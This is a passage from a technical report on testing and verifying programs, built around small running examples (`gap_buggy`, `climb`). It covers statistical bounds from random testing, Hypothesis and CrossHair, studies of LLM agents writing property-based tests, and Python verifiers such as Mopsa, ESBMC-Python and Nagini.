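After n draws without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996.

If the failure rate were 3/n or more, n tests would all pass at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the program's failure rate is below 3/n. To work out how likely the program is to be free of bugs, we would also need an estimate, made before testing, of how common bugs of each size are.

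The table applies the rule to the running example, with every pair of inputs equally likely. The third column gives the limit on the failure rate as a number of pairs.

| Uniform draws | Limit on failure rate | Pairs that could still fail | Chance of finding the bug in `gap_buggy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 | 86% |

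In `gap_buggy`, 2 of the 1,002,001 pairs fail, or about one in 500,000. With 100 fresh uniform draws every night, finding the bug would take almost 14 years on average. Reaching a 95% chance of finding it takes about 1.5 million draws, which is more than the total number of pairs, because random draws repeat some pairs and miss others. Testing every pair once would be certain to find the bug.

Even 100 draws is more than some developers use. Hypothesis users can set the number, and de Oliveira and colleagues found that the most common choice was 10, in 21 of the 57 cases they counted. A program that fails on a quarter of its inputs can still pass ten independent draws.

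### Why Hypothesis' draws are neither uniform nor independent

The rule of three assumes that draws are independent and come from the same distribution. Hypothesis violates both assumptions by design. Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution* explains that the developers tune the library to find bugs in as few runs as possible, not for a uniform or realistic spread of inputs. Users choose which inputs are possible but not how likely each one is. The developers argue that people choose these probabilities badly because they concentrate on the bugs they already suspect.

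For a range of whole numbers, Hypothesis makes the two ends and the values next to them more likely. Suppose that an output of exactly 1000 were unsafe in the running example. Only two pairs would fail, (0, 1000) and (1000, 0), so uniform draws would find this bug no more often than the one in `gap_buggy`. But if each input had, say, a 1 in 64 chance of being 0 and the same chance of being 1000, then 100 pairs would find the bug about 5% of the time instead of 0.02%.

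Hypothesis also copies values from one part of an earlier input to another, to catch bugs that appear only when two values are equal. With uniform draws, x equals y in one of every 1,001 pairs on average, so 100 draws have less than a 10% chance of including an equal pair. Copying makes such pairs more common, but it also makes later inputs depend on earlier ones, so there is no single failure rate p to put into the formula.

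Since version 6.131.1, released in April 2025, Hypothesis has also searched the program's source code for constants and sometimes used them as inputs. This would make the bug much easier to find if the faulty condition were `x == 617 and y == 641`. But the actual condition contains only the product, 395,497, and the other constant in `gap_buggy` is 5000. Both are too large to be permitted inputs. Hypothesis also has its own list of whole numbers that often expose bugs, such as powers of 2 and their neighbors, but these are too large as well, since all are at least 50,000 in absolute value. There is therefore little reason to expect Hypothesis to do much better than uniform draws on `gap_buggy`.

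A passed Hypothesis test therefore gives no numerical limit on the failure rate. A developer who needs one can draw inputs independently with Python's `random` module. The limit applies only to the distribution they draw from, so the inputs should resemble those the program will receive in use.

### Inputs that must satisfy a condition

Many functions accept only certain inputs. A binary search, for example, needs a sorted list. A test can generate any list and call `assume()` to discard the unsorted ones, but a random list of ten different numbers is sorted only about once in 3.6 million tries. Since January 2026, Hypothesis has stopped trying once there is 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs meet the condition. This is the same reasoning as the rule of three. If attempts are independent and none succeeds, Hypothesis stops after 459, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01.

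Generating a list and then sorting it is better because it makes every input valid. For more complicated data, such a generator can be hard to write. De Oliveira and colleagues examined 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programming forum Stack Overflow and found that 37% were about generating data, more than any other subject.

Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Etna* that the best way to generate test inputs depends on how rare valid inputs are. Their simplest example is the binary search tree, a branching structure in which every value is larger than those to its left and smaller than those to its right. Generating random trees and discarding the invalid ones is enough to find all the bugs in a well-known set of examples. This method works less well for red-black trees, which must also obey rules that keep them balanced, and it is hopeless for C programs that never trigger undefined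 behaviour. Generators that build only valid inputs can be extremely effective, but some are so hard to write that researchers have published papers about a single one.

Etna is a platform for comparing generators. It puts a known bug into a program and pairs it with a property that the bug violates. Each generator gets ten attempts of 60 seconds by default, and it solves the task only if it finds the bug in all ten. This is strict, since a generator with a 90% chance of finding the bug in each attempt would solve the task only 35% of the time. Keles and colleagues count bugs found rather than the lines of code a test runs because running more lines does not always find more bugs. Their experiments cover Haskell, Rocq, OCaml, Racket and Rust, so they do not show how Hypothesis compares.

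### Searching instead of sampling

Hypothesis can also use earlier results to choose new inputs. If a test calls `target(score)`, Hypothesis changes inputs in ways that raise the score, a method known as hill climbing. In an example from the documentation, a test requires (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) to differ by less than 2. Floating-point rounding can make the difference larger for numbers up to 10^100, but the test almost always passes unless it uses the difference as its target. The developers recommend at least 1,000 inputs, and the benefit becomes obvious at around 10,000.

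A poor target can lead the search away from the bug. In `gap_buggy`, the natural target is the output, which is largest when x and y are far apart. The search would move towards the corners of the input square and away from the faulty pair, 617 and 641, which is close to the diagonal. A target that measured how close x × y was to 395,497 would help, but only a developer who already suspected the bug would choose it.

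HypoFuzz, an add-on to Hypothesis, instead favours inputs that make the code behave in new ways. This doesn't help either, because the code takes the same path for a product of 395,496 as for any other wrong product. Another add-on, CrossHair, uses an SMT solver to choose inputs.

For neural networks, the usual search follows the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the inputs raises the output fastest. Training software already calculates gradients to adjust a network's weights, and it can do the same for the inputs. The search repeats these steps:

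1. Run the network on an input and compute the gradient.
2. Move the input a short distance in that direction.
3. If any value has left its permitted range, return it to the nearest limit.
4. Stop if the output is unsafe.

This method is usually called projected gradient descent, or projected gradient ascent when the goal is to increase a value. In the running example, suppose outputs above 900 are unsafe and the search starts at x = 300 and y = 800. The output there is y − x, so it rises as x falls and y rises. With steps of 100 for each input, the search moves to (200, 900), then (100, 1000), then (0, 1000), with y staying at its upper limit of 1000 in the last step. The outputs are 700, 900 and 1000, so the third step finds a counterexample.

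The search can also get stuck. If it starts at x = 500 and y = 500, both neurons are exactly at the bend in the ReLU curve. Most software treats the slope there as zero, so the search never moves.

The search can also stop at a local maximum that is not the highest. Suppose y can go only up to 500. From any start where y is greater than x, the search ends at x = 0 and y = 500, where the output is 500 and every small change lowers it or leaves the input set. The search then misses the output of 1000 at x = 1000 and y = 0. A quarter of all starting points fail this way. Restarting from random points solves the problem here, since the chance that ten starts all fail is about one in a million. A larger network may have many more local maxima, and nobody knows in advance how many starts it needs.

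Gradient search, which SuperSimple used in the 2026 competition, often works well. But the inputs it visits are not a random sample, because each step depends on the last. If the search finds nothing, the rule of three applies only to the number of independent starting points. Ten searches of 1,000 steps each visit 10,000 inputs, but they bound the failure rate at 26%, not 0.03%.

### Dijkstra's argument

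Dijkstra's claim that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence rests on four premises:

1. A program is correct only if it gives an acceptable output for every permitted input.
2. A test run shows the output for one input.
3. If we treat the program as a black box, its outputs on some inputs tell us nothing certain about its outputs on others.
4. The program has far more permitted inputs than anyone can run.

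It follows that after any practical number of passed tests, an untested input could still fail.

When the input set is small, as it is for `gap`, running every input is a proof. Hypothesis sometimes does this automatically. If a test takes one whole number from 0 to 19, the library stops after 20 cases instead of 100 because no others remain. The proof also requires that the program always give the same output for the same input. A function that reads the clock could pass every test today and fail tomorrow. Dijkstra's "never" is too strong for a repeatable program with few inputs, although it was reasonable for his multiplier, which had too many inputs to try.

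Statistical testers accept all four premises and conclude only that failures are rare. With enough random draws, they could also conclude that there are probably none. If about 3 million uniform draws on `gap` produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 1,002,001 with 95% confidence. Even one bad pair would give a failure rate that high, so we could say with the same confidence that no pair fails. Running every pair once takes a third as many runs and makes the result certain.

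For the network version, even this is impossible. If an output of exactly 1000 were unsafe, the network would have two counterexamples among infinitely many real inputs, so it would be unsafe although its failure rate was zero.

Dijkstra's own answer was to stop treating the program as a black box and read its code. The code of `gap` computes x − y on one side of the line x = y and y − x on the other. Each side is a triangle, and a linear function on a triangle is largest at a corner. The corners of the two triangles are the corners of the input square, where the outputs are 0, 1000, 1000 and 0. Four test runs and a reading of the code therefore prove that the output never exceeds 1000. `gap_buggy` passes the same four tests but is still unsafe, because it is not linear on each triangle, which can be seen only by reading its code.

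The argument doesn't establish how likely a bug is to survive a set of tests. If most mistakes make a program fail on many inputs, a short test will catch most of them. Bugs as narrow as the one in `gap_buggy` will usually survive. Which kind is more common depends on how people and AI systems write software.

### How well the tests find bugs

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis. For 40 projects, they measured how many mutations (small deliberate changes to the code) the tests detected. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many as the average unit test, for which a developer chooses the inputs. This per-test comparison does not adjust for running time, and Hypothesis normally runs each test on 100 inputs. The ratio also does not apply to whole test suites, because a project may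 have many more unit tests than property-based ones.

The most effective tests looked for exceptions, checked whether a collection contained an item, or checked the type of a result. They found over 19 times as many mutations as other property-based tests. These properties are among the simplest to write, so a developer can start without a complete description of what the code should do.

Of the mutations that the property-based tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. That is typical of bugs that affect many inputs. A bug that makes 7% of inputs fail, for instance, would show up within 20 independent draws about three quarters of the time. But the 76% leaves out mutations that the tests never found, and the tests are most likely to miss bugs that affect few inputs. Real bugs can be this rare too. The developers of Hypothesis report finding new bugs in SymPy, a Python library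 for algebra, only after several million inputs.

Most Hypothesis tests check fairly small pieces of code. The developers of Hypothesis have published a collection of 28,928 tests from 1,529 repositories. The average test runs about 30 lines of the project's own code, though some run entire programs.

AI agents can now write these tests. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 look for bugs in 100 Python packages. The agent read each module's code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests, examined the failures and reported those it judged to be real bugs. It produced 984 reports on 933 modules, at a total cost of $5,474.

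Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the package's maintainers. With so small a sample, the true share of valid reports could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases. Maaz and colleagues estimate that each valid bug cost about $10, which may be too low because they took the sample from the 80% of reports that Claude had scored highest. Of the 21 reports that an improved scoring system ranked highest, 18 were valid.

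The researchers reported five bugs to maintainers, who merged fixes for three. One was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution should never return a negative number, but rounding errors sometimes made it do so. Whether the function can return a negative number is a simple reachability question, with the negative numbers as the unsafe set.

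Another report concerned a function in the dateutil package that computes the date of Easter. The agent assumed that the date should always be a Sunday and found years in which it was not. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. The agent's rule was therefore wrong, although the inputs did break it.

An agent that takes its properties from the code can make the opposite mistake: if the code is consistently wrong, the agent may treat that behaviour as correct. For example, it could read `gap_buggy` and conclude that the function should return 5000 when the product is 395,497. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Spec-Driven PBT* by having an agent write properties from the specification before it looked at the code.

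They compared this agent with one that saw only the code, using a version of the method from Maaz and colleagues. Both used Claude Opus 5 to test 25 applications that AI agents had built from written requirements. The results were:

| | Specification first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Likely bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this agent alone | 56 | 43 |

The two agents found 169 bugs in total, including 70 that both found. Of the bugs that only the specification-first agent found, 61% were incorrect calculations or state transitions. Of those that only the code-only agent found, the largest group (49%) came from invalid or extreme inputs that the application failed to reject. A developer who used only one agent would therefore miss many bugs of the kind that the other tends to find.

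The bug counts depend on the judgment of another copy of Claude Opus 5, which decided which failed tests revealed real bugs without knowing which agent had written them. People checked only 25 of the bugs. The two agents also had different instructions, so the specification may not explain the whole difference in their bug counts. In a closer comparison, an agent that took its properties only from the specification found fewer bugs than one that took them only from the code. The main method therefore lets the agent add properties after it has read the code.

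Shukla and colleagues also used a benchmark whose creators had planted 365 bugs in 40 popular Python libraries. The specification-first agent found 321 of them and the code-driven agent found 309. Both agents found 288 of the bugs, and both missed 23. They could read the libraries' documentation this time, which may be why their results overlapped so much.

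## Verifying ordinary Python code

A trained network is a fixed list of arithmetic steps on numbers, so a verifier can count its additions and ReLUs in advance. In ordinary Python code, the number of steps, the types of the values and even the meaning of a minus sign can depend on the input.

### Why Python is hard to analyse

A loop may run once or a million times, and a recursive function may call itself as many times. A feed-forward network has neither loops nor recursion.

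Python works out the type of each value only when the program runs. `gap(3, 10)` returns 7. `gap(True, 3)` returns 2, because Python treats `True` as 1, and `gap("a", "b")` raises a `TypeError`, because Python can't subtract strings. A programmer can also define a class with its own subtraction, so `x - y` may run any code. Monat (2021), in *Static Type and Value Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Python Programs*, adds that programs can change the structure of an object while they run, inspect their own objects, and execute text as code with `eval`.

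Python's integers have no upper limit. A verifier that stores them in 32 or 64 bits may report an overflow that can't happen in Python, or miss a bug that needs a larger number. SMT solvers can reason about integers of any size, but no algorithm can decide every formula that multiplies integer variables together.

Almost any line of Python can raise an exception, for instance by dividing by zero or looking up a missing dictionary key. The program then jumps to the handler that catches the exception, which may be in another function, so the code has many more possible paths than are apparent from its layout.

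Two names can also refer to the same object:

```python
a = [1, 2]
b = a
b.append(3)    # a is now [1, 2, 3] as well
```

An analyser that overlooked this would record two items in `a`, and could return "safe" for a program that crashes.

Much of Python's standard library and most of its numerical software run as compiled C. When a program calls `numpy.sqrt`, a verifier that handles only Python source cannot analyze that function. It needs a hand-written substitute for the function, or it must assume that any result is possible.

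Python didn't even have a formal specification when Fromherz, Ouadjaout and Miné (2018), in *Static Value Analysis of Python Programs by Abstract Interpretation*, built an analyser for a large part of the language, so they first had to write a mathematical description of what Python programs do. (A formal model of the interpreter followed in 2026.)

### A loop to verify

This function is small enough to follow through four different methods:

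```python
def climb(x, y):
    n = 0
    while x < y:
        x += 1
        n += 1
    return n
```

The function counts the steps from x up to y and returns 0 if x is at least y, so it computes ReLU(y − x), the second neuron of the running example. The inputs are again whole numbers from 0 to 1000, and outputs above 1200 are unsafe. The largest possible output is 1000, so the function is safe.

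### Abstract interpretation and widening

An interval analyser keeps a box of possible values for the top of the loop, where Python tests whether x < y. At the start, x and y are between 0 and 1000 and n is 0. If the test succeeds, x is at most 999, because y is at most 1000. The body of the loop then puts x between 1 and 1000 and n at 1. When the program returns to the top, the analyser enlarges the box to cover both the old and new values. This leaves x between 0 and 1000 and puts n between 0 and 1. A second pass puts n between 0 and 2, and a third between 0 and 3.

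The real loop stops after at most 1000 rounds, but this analysis never stops, because the box still contains x = 0 and y = 1000 after any number of passes. Another round therefore always looks possible, and the upper bound on n keeps rising.

Widening guarantees that the analysis ends. If a limit has moved since the last pass, the analyser replaces it with infinity, which can happen only once per limit. Here the range of n becomes 0 to infinity. The next pass gives values of n from 1 to infinity, which the box already contains, so the box stops changing, meaning it is a fixed point. This box must contain every state the loop can reach, because it contains the starting states and each round of the loop takes any state in the box to a state in the box.

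Widening causes a false alarm here because, with no upper limit on n, the enclosure includes outputs above 1200. Some analysers first widen to intermediate values, such as constants that appear in the program, but n would exceed those too. Others follow widening with narrowing, which analyses the loop again and keeps any limits its test imposes. For the loop `while n < 1000: n += 1`, starting from 0, narrowing brings the range back to 0 to 1000, so n is exactly 1000 when the loop ends. In `climb`, narrowing can't restore an upper limit because the test doesn't mention n.

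The box doesn't record how variables relate, so it misses that n never exceeds x. This is true at the start, when n is 0 and x is at least 0, and it stays true because each round adds 1 to both. An analyser that stores limits on differences such as n − x finds this on the first pass, without widening. Since x is at most 1000, so is n, and the verdict is "safe". Zonotopes helped with the network because they also track relations between variables.

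### Mopsa

Mopsa (Modular Open Platform for Static Analysis) is an abstract interpreter for C, Python and programs that mix the two. According to *Design of a Modular Platform for Static Analysis* (Miné, Ouadjaout and colleagues, 2019), Mopsa covers all possible executions, always terminates and needs no annotations, but may raise false alarms.

Mopsa reports uncaught exceptions in Python programs. This is a reachability problem in which the unsafe states are crashes. Mopsa can also check other properties written as `assert` statements, because a failed `assert` raises an exception.

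The analysis by Fromherz and colleagues inferred the values of variables and run-time errors. It tracked each variable separately, so it could not have recorded that n is at most x. In *Static Type Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Python Programs*, Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné (2020) concentrated on type errors. Their analysis had to follow every exception through the program, since a later handler might catch the error and make it harmless. It is sound, and it handled programs of a few thousand lines, including the small command-line tool PathPicker.

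Monat and colleagues relied on Typeshed, a public collection of type annotations, for the standard library. These annotations give a function's argument and return types but leave out the exceptions it may raise. A verdict of "no uncaught exceptions" therefore depends on the assumption that library functions raise no exceptions beyond those the analyser models.

In his doctoral thesis, Monat went on to analyse Python together with the C libraries it calls. The analyser switches between the two languages whenever the program does, so it can also find errors in the C code, but it needs the library's source code.

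### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking considers only the first k iterations of each loop. It replaces each loop with k copies of its body and uses an SMT solver to check whether the resulting code can reach an unsafe state.

Let s stand for the values of x, y and n at the top of the loop. I(s) means that s is a possible starting state, and P(s) means that s is safe. T(s, s′) means that one round leads from s to s′, or that the loop has ended and s′ is the same as s. The solver receives the formula

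> I(s₀) and T(s₀, s₁) and … and T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and (not P(s₀) or … or not P(sₖ))

For `climb`, the initial condition I requires that x and y are between 0 and 1000 and that n is 0. The transition T adds 1 to both x and n if x < y, and the safety property P is n ≤ 1200. A solution describes a run that becomes unsafe within k rounds, and the values of x and y in s₀ are the counterexample. If there is no solution, no run becomes unsafe within k rounds.

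That may be a weak result if k is small. Suppose that outputs above 900 were unsafe and k were 10. The inputs x = 0 and y = 1000 are a counterexample, but n can't exceed 10 in ten rounds, so the formula has no solution. The solver has fully checked only the inputs for which the loop ends within ten rounds. These are 511,456 of the 1,002,001 pairs, and the loop never runs for 501,501 of them. The formula first has a solution at k = 901.

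A tool can check whether k was large enough by adding an unwinding assertion, which tests that the loop has ended after k rounds. For `climb`, this assertion fails up to k = 999 and holds from k = 1000, where the bounded proof becomes a proof for every input. The developers of veripp, which runs the model checker ESBMC on C and C++ code, warn that ESBMC prints "verification failed" when an unwinding assertion fails, even though this means that k was too small and the program may have no bug.

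### k-induction

If a loop has no maximum number of rounds, no value of k is enough. k-induction can still produce a proof. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, describe its two parts:

1. The base case is the bounded check above. No run may violate the property within k steps.
2. The inductive step takes any k consecutive states that satisfy the property, whether or not a real run can reach them, and checks that the next state satisfies it too.

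If the base case and the inductive step both succeed, the property holds for runs of any length. A first violation would have to come after k safe states in a row, and the inductive step rules this out.

For `climb`, the base case succeeds but the inductive step fails at k = 1. The solver returns the state x = 0, y = 1000, n = 1200. This state is safe, but one more round raises n to 1201, which violates the property. No real run reaches the returned state, but the formula does not exclude it. With k = 2 the step still fails, because the solver can start one round earlier, at n = 1199.

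Extra facts about the loop can exclude such states. If the formula includes the fact that x and y stay between 0 and 1000, the inductive step succeeds at k = 1001, because x can't rise 1001 times in a row. If it also includes n ≤ x, the step succeeds at k = 1, since the next value of n is at most the next value of x, which is at most 1000.

ESBMC can get such facts from interval analysis, which would supply the ranges of x and y but not n ≤ x. According to Dantas and colleagues, interval analysis raised the number of programs ESBMC could prove correct by up to 7%. A language model can also suggest facts. ESBMC checks them with the SMT solver before using them, so a wrong suggestion doesn't affect the proof.

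### How ESBMC-Python works

ESBMC began in 2009 as a model checker for C. Its developers have since added front ends for other languages, each of which translates source code into a common internal form. Farias, Menezes and colleagues introduced the Python front end in *ESBMC-Python* (2024).

The front end parses the program with Python's own `ast` module and then adds missing types. According to ESBMC's *Overview*, the front end infers these from constants, variables with known types, expressions and the classes of objects. After `n = 0`, for example, both `n` and `n + 1` are integers. Dantas and colleagues write that if a type remains ambiguous, the tool either rejects that path or approximates it in a way that allows more behaviour than the real code.

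Python objects become C structures, which are records with named fields, including a tag for the object's type. A `Point` object with coordinates 3 and 4 would become a record with the `Point` tag and the two numbers. When a program calls a method that the object's own class doesn't define, the front end looks for it in the parent classes.

ESBMC then turns the program into simple assignments and jumps, unrolls the loops, and gives every assignment its own variable, so that `x += 1` becomes an equation such as x₂ = x₁ + 1. The result is the formula C ∧ ¬P, where C describes the program and P is the property.

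To check `climb`, a user would annotate its arguments and result as `int` and add these lines:

```python
x: int = __VERIFIER_nondet_int()
y: int = __VERIFIER_nondet_int()
__ESBMC_assume(0 <= x and x <= 1000)
__ESBMC_assume(0 <= y and y <= 1000)
assert climb(x, y) <= 1200
```

The first two lines allow x and y to be any integers, the next two restrict them to the input set, and the last states the property. The user should also choose the bound with `--unwind`, because ESBMC's *Usage* gives its default as 1.

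Farias and colleagues use a recursive factorial function as their example. The input n is between 1 and 5, and the program asserts that the result is never 120. With a bound of 5, ESBMC-Python returns the counterexample n = 5. It prints this value as 32 bits, although Python's integers have no fixed size. In 32-bit arithmetic, the factorial of 13 wraps around to 1,932,053,504, whereas Python correctly returns 6,227,020,800.

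### The 2024 results

Farias and colleagues had no standard set of Python programs to test on, so they wrote 85 programs in 15 categories, such as loops, classes and imports. Each category included both correct and faulty programs. ESBMC-Python gave the right verdict on all 85, taking about 30 milliseconds per program on average.

This shows that the translation worked for the tool's claimed features. It doesn't show how well the tool handles code that other people wrote for other purposes, and the running times suggest that the programs were very small. Farias and colleagues use "soundness" to mean that the tool never reports a correct program as faulty, which is the reverse of its meaning in this report.

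The tool's developers also tried it on real code, the Python specification of how computers on the Ethereum blockchain reach agreement. The specification has type annotations throughout, which suited the tool, but the developers had to add support for 64-, 128- and 256-bit integers. They checked each function separately, allowing any arguments of the right types.

ESBMC-Python found a division by zero in a function that computes integer square roots. The function added 1 to an unsigned 64-bit integer and later divided by the result. The sum overflows to zero only when the integer is 2^64 − 1, the largest possible value, so uniform random testing would almost never find the bug. Hypothesis might, because it tests values at the ends of a range more often. The maintainers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

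### ESBMC-Python in 2026

The tool now supports much more of Python. ESBMC's *Supported Features* lists exceptions, inheritance, dictionaries, most common string methods and a large part of the `math` module. A user can check whether a line is reachable under some condition by writing `__ESBMC_cover(x > 100)` at that point in the program.

ESBMC's *Limitations* describes many remaining gaps in its Python support, including set comprehensions, loops over tuples and sorting with a `key` function. If ESBMC reports an error for one of these, the user loses some time but isn't misled.

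Other gaps can lead to a wrong verdict. ESBMC replaces `np.sqrt` and `np.sin` with stubs that return a constant, so a proof about code that calls them doesn't verify its numerical results. It assumes that text typed by a user has at most 256 characters, so it misses any bug that requires longer input. It represents a value that may be an integer or a float as a float, but a 64-bit float can't represent some large integers exactly, such as 2^53 + 1.

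ESBMC's Python version has a known fault in checking programs with threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. In one example, two threads each read a shared counter, add 1 and write the result back. If both read 0 before either writes, the counter ends at 1 instead of 2. ESBMC finds this bug when the program is written in C but reports the same program in Python as successfully verified, so its Python version is unsound for this kind of program.

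*LLM-Assisted Translation and Bounded Model Checking of Python Code* (2026) avoids a Python front end by using a language model to translate Python into C for existing C verifiers. The approach coordinated several kinds of analysis tool and found all the planted bugs in 23 test programs, but it is limited to programs of 15 to 50 lines with bounded loops and fixed-size data. A "safe" verdict on the C code applies to the Python code only if the translation preserved its behaviour.

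### Symbolic and concolic execution

Symbolic execution follows one path through a program at a time, treating the inputs as unknowns and recording the conditions under which the program takes that path. An SMT solver can then find an input that meets those conditions.

Suppose the loop in `climb` runs exactly three times. The conditions are

> x < y, x + 1 < y, x + 2 < y, x + 3 ≥ y

so y is x + 3. The function returns 3, which is safe. This one path accounts for 998 input pairs. The loop can run any number of times from 0 to 1000, so `climb` has 1,001 paths, and a tool that finishes all of them has proved the function safe.

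Concolic execution, from "concrete" and "symbolic", runs the program on a real input and records the branch conditions along the way. The tool then reverses one condition and solves for an input that takes a different path. For example, the loop runs twice when x = 300 and y = 302. Reversing the final condition, x + 2 ≥ y, gives x + 2 < y. A solver might then return x = 0 and y = 3, which makes the loop run three times.

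CrossHair, a Python tool by Phillip Schanely, works in a similar way but keeps its inputs symbolic for as long as it can. *How Does It Work?* explains that CrossHair calls the real function instead of translating the program. It passes in objects that behave like ordinary Python values but contain formulas for the SMT solver Z3. Adding 1 to a symbolic x, for example, produces an object containing the formula x + 1. Symbolic integers use Z3's integers, which have no size limit, like Python's.

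When Python evaluates the condition in `while x < y`, CrossHair uses Z3 to check whether it can be true and whether it can be false. If only one result is possible, CrossHair returns it. Otherwise, it picks one at random, adds it to the conditions for this path, and records the choice so that it can pick differently next time. If the function raises an exception or breaks the stated property, CrossHair uses Z3 to find concrete input values.

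This is an efficient way to find the bug in `gap_buggy`. CrossHair can follow the path where `x * y == 395497` is true and use Z3 to search for values of `x` and `y` that satisfy the equation. If Z3 can solve the multiplication, the solution immediately gives inputs that trigger the bug.

CrossHair is less suited to `climb`. If outputs above 900 were unsafe, only paths with at least 901 rounds would produce an unsafe output. If CrossHair chose at random whether to continue after each round, the chance of continuing that long would be 1 in 2^901. It improves the odds by recording earlier choices, but it would still have to work through hundreds of shorter paths.

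CrossHair's *Related Work* states that the tool is good at finding counterexamples but "cannot generally prove that properties hold". It may run out of time before it has explored every path. Calls to C code can also force CrossHair to replace a symbolic value with a single real one, because many C functions accept only real Python values. The rest of the path then covers only that value. According to CrossHair's *Limitations*, the tool may also incorrectly analyze code that checks whether two names refer to the same object.

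CrossHair sometimes finishes every path and reports "Confirmed over all paths". Its developers say that users may treat this message as a proof, apart from a list of exceptions. Errors in CrossHair can also make the message wrong. According to its changelog, the developers fixed a fault in array comparison in a version released in 2026. The fault had led CrossHair to confirm properties that had counterexamples.

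### CrossHair inside Hypothesis

Developers can use CrossHair to choose the inputs for an existing Hypothesis test by changing one setting:

```python
from hypothesis import given, settings, strategies as st

coordinate = st.integers(0, 1000)

@settings(backend="crosshair")
@given(coordinate, coordinate)
def test_gap_buggy(x, y):
    assert gap_buggy(x, y) <= 1200
```

Hypothesis builds every input from five basic types of value: booleans, integers, floats, strings and bytes. The *hypothesis-crosshair* plugin supplies symbolic versions of these, so it also works with strategies for more complicated data. When it finds a possible failure, it reruns the test with ordinary values to check, according to Schanely's changelog for the plugin.

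If CrossHair exhausts all paths, it can signal that the test is verified. Hypothesis may then try more inputs from another source, and if one fails, it reports that the verification was unsound. This check goes back to *Hybrid concrete/symbolic testing*, a set of design notes for combining the tools, which recommends testing some examples even after a successful proof. Schanely's list of changes includes a May 2025 fix for an incorrect "verified" signal, the kind of error this check is meant to catch.

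The plugin is still labelled pre-alpha. Version 0.0.31, from October 2026, added an option, off by default, to stop the symbolic search after a number of attempts that reach no new code. Hypothesis then continues with its usual random inputs. The option could save time on many programs, but it would be a poor choice for `climb`, where the longer paths run the same lines repeatedly.

### Contracts and loop invariants

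In deductive verification, the programmer explains why the code is correct, and a tool checks the explanation. The programmer writes a contract for each function, with a precondition that describes the permitted inputs and a postcondition that describes what must be true of the result. Each loop usually needs an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop.

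Nagini is a deductive verifier for Python that Marco Eilers and Peter Müller of ETH Zurich presented in 2018. It works on code with type annotations. A contract for `climb` could look like this:

```python
from nagini_contracts.contracts import *

def climb(x: int, y: int) -> int:
    Requires(0 <= x and x <= 1000)
    Requires(0 <= y and y <= 1000)
    Ensures(Result() <= 1000)
    n = 0
    while x < y:
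        Invariant(n <= x and x <= 1000)
        x += 1
        n += 1
    return n
```

The proof has three parts:

1. The invariant is true at the start, because n is 0 and x is between 0 and 1000.
2. Each round preserves it. If n ≤ x, then n + 1 ≤ x + 1. The loop runs only if x < y, so x + 1 is at most y, which is at most 1000.
3. When the loop ends, n ≤ x and x ≤ 1000 together give n ≤ 1000.

Each part is a short formula that doesn't depend on how many times the loop runs. The proof would be just as short if the upper limit on the inputs were 10^100 instead of 1000. Bounded model checking would then need 10^100 copies of the loop.

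Finding the invariant is difficult. If the programmer wrote only n ≤ 1200, the second part would fail, as k-induction did, because the verifier would have to allow for another round starting at n = 1200. An error from the verifier may therefore mean that the invariant is incomplete, even though the program is correct.

This proof shows that the result is at most 1000 if `climb` returns, but it doesn't show that `climb` returns. To prove that the loop ends, the programmer can identify a quantity, such as y − x, that falls in every round and can't fall forever. CrossHair's documentation describes the need for invariants and termination proofs as the main drawback of full verification with tools like Nagini.

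Nagini also uses contracts to control changes to shared objects. A function may change an object's field only if its contract gives it permission, and no two parts of the program can hold that permission at once. The verifier can then rule out unexpected changes through another name or thread.

### No Python category at SV-COMP

The annual Competition on Software Verification, or SV-COMP, does for ordinary programs roughly what VNN-COMP does for neural networks. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give the size of the latest edition:

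| Language or format | Verifiers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| C | 61 | 36,402 |
| Java | 11 | 1,731 |
| SV-LIB | 3 | 254 |

SV-LIB is a new format for verification problems, in which every program has a precisely defined meaning. Beyer and Strejček regret that C and Java lack such definitions.

The competition has no category for Python. In 2024, Mopsa won the software systems category and ESBMC placed fourth of 30 verifiers overall, but both were verifying C programs. These results give some confidence in the parts of the tools that all languages share, but they don't test the Python front ends, where the constant square roots and the missed thread bug come from.

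SV-COMP also uses separate programs, called validators, to check the evidence for many verdicts. In 2026 they examined 229,118 pieces of evidence about C programs. By comparison, ESBMC-Python's published test set consists of 85 programs written by its developers.

### The four approaches compared

The table assumes that each tool models the relevant Python features correctly.

| Approach and tool | What it can prove | What it can refute | What the user must supply |
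|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation (Mopsa) | safety for all inputs and any number of loop rounds, if the enclosure is tight enough | usually nothing, because an alarm may be false | the program, and assertions for properties other than crashes |
| Bounded model checking (ESBMC-Python) | safety for the first k rounds, or for all runs if the unwinding assertion holds or k-induction succeeds | any violation within k rounds, with an input that causes it | input limits, assertions, a value for k, and types that the tool can't infer |
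| Symbolic execution (CrossHair) | safety on each path it finishes, and for all inputs only if it finishes every path without fixing a symbolic value | violations on the paths it reaches, with an input that causes them | the property, and types or Hypothesis strategies for the inputs |
| Deductive verification (Nagini) | whatever the contract states, for all permitted inputs and any number of rounds | usually nothing, because a proof may fail for lack of a good invariant | type annotations, contracts, loop invariants, and sometimes a reason why each loop ends |

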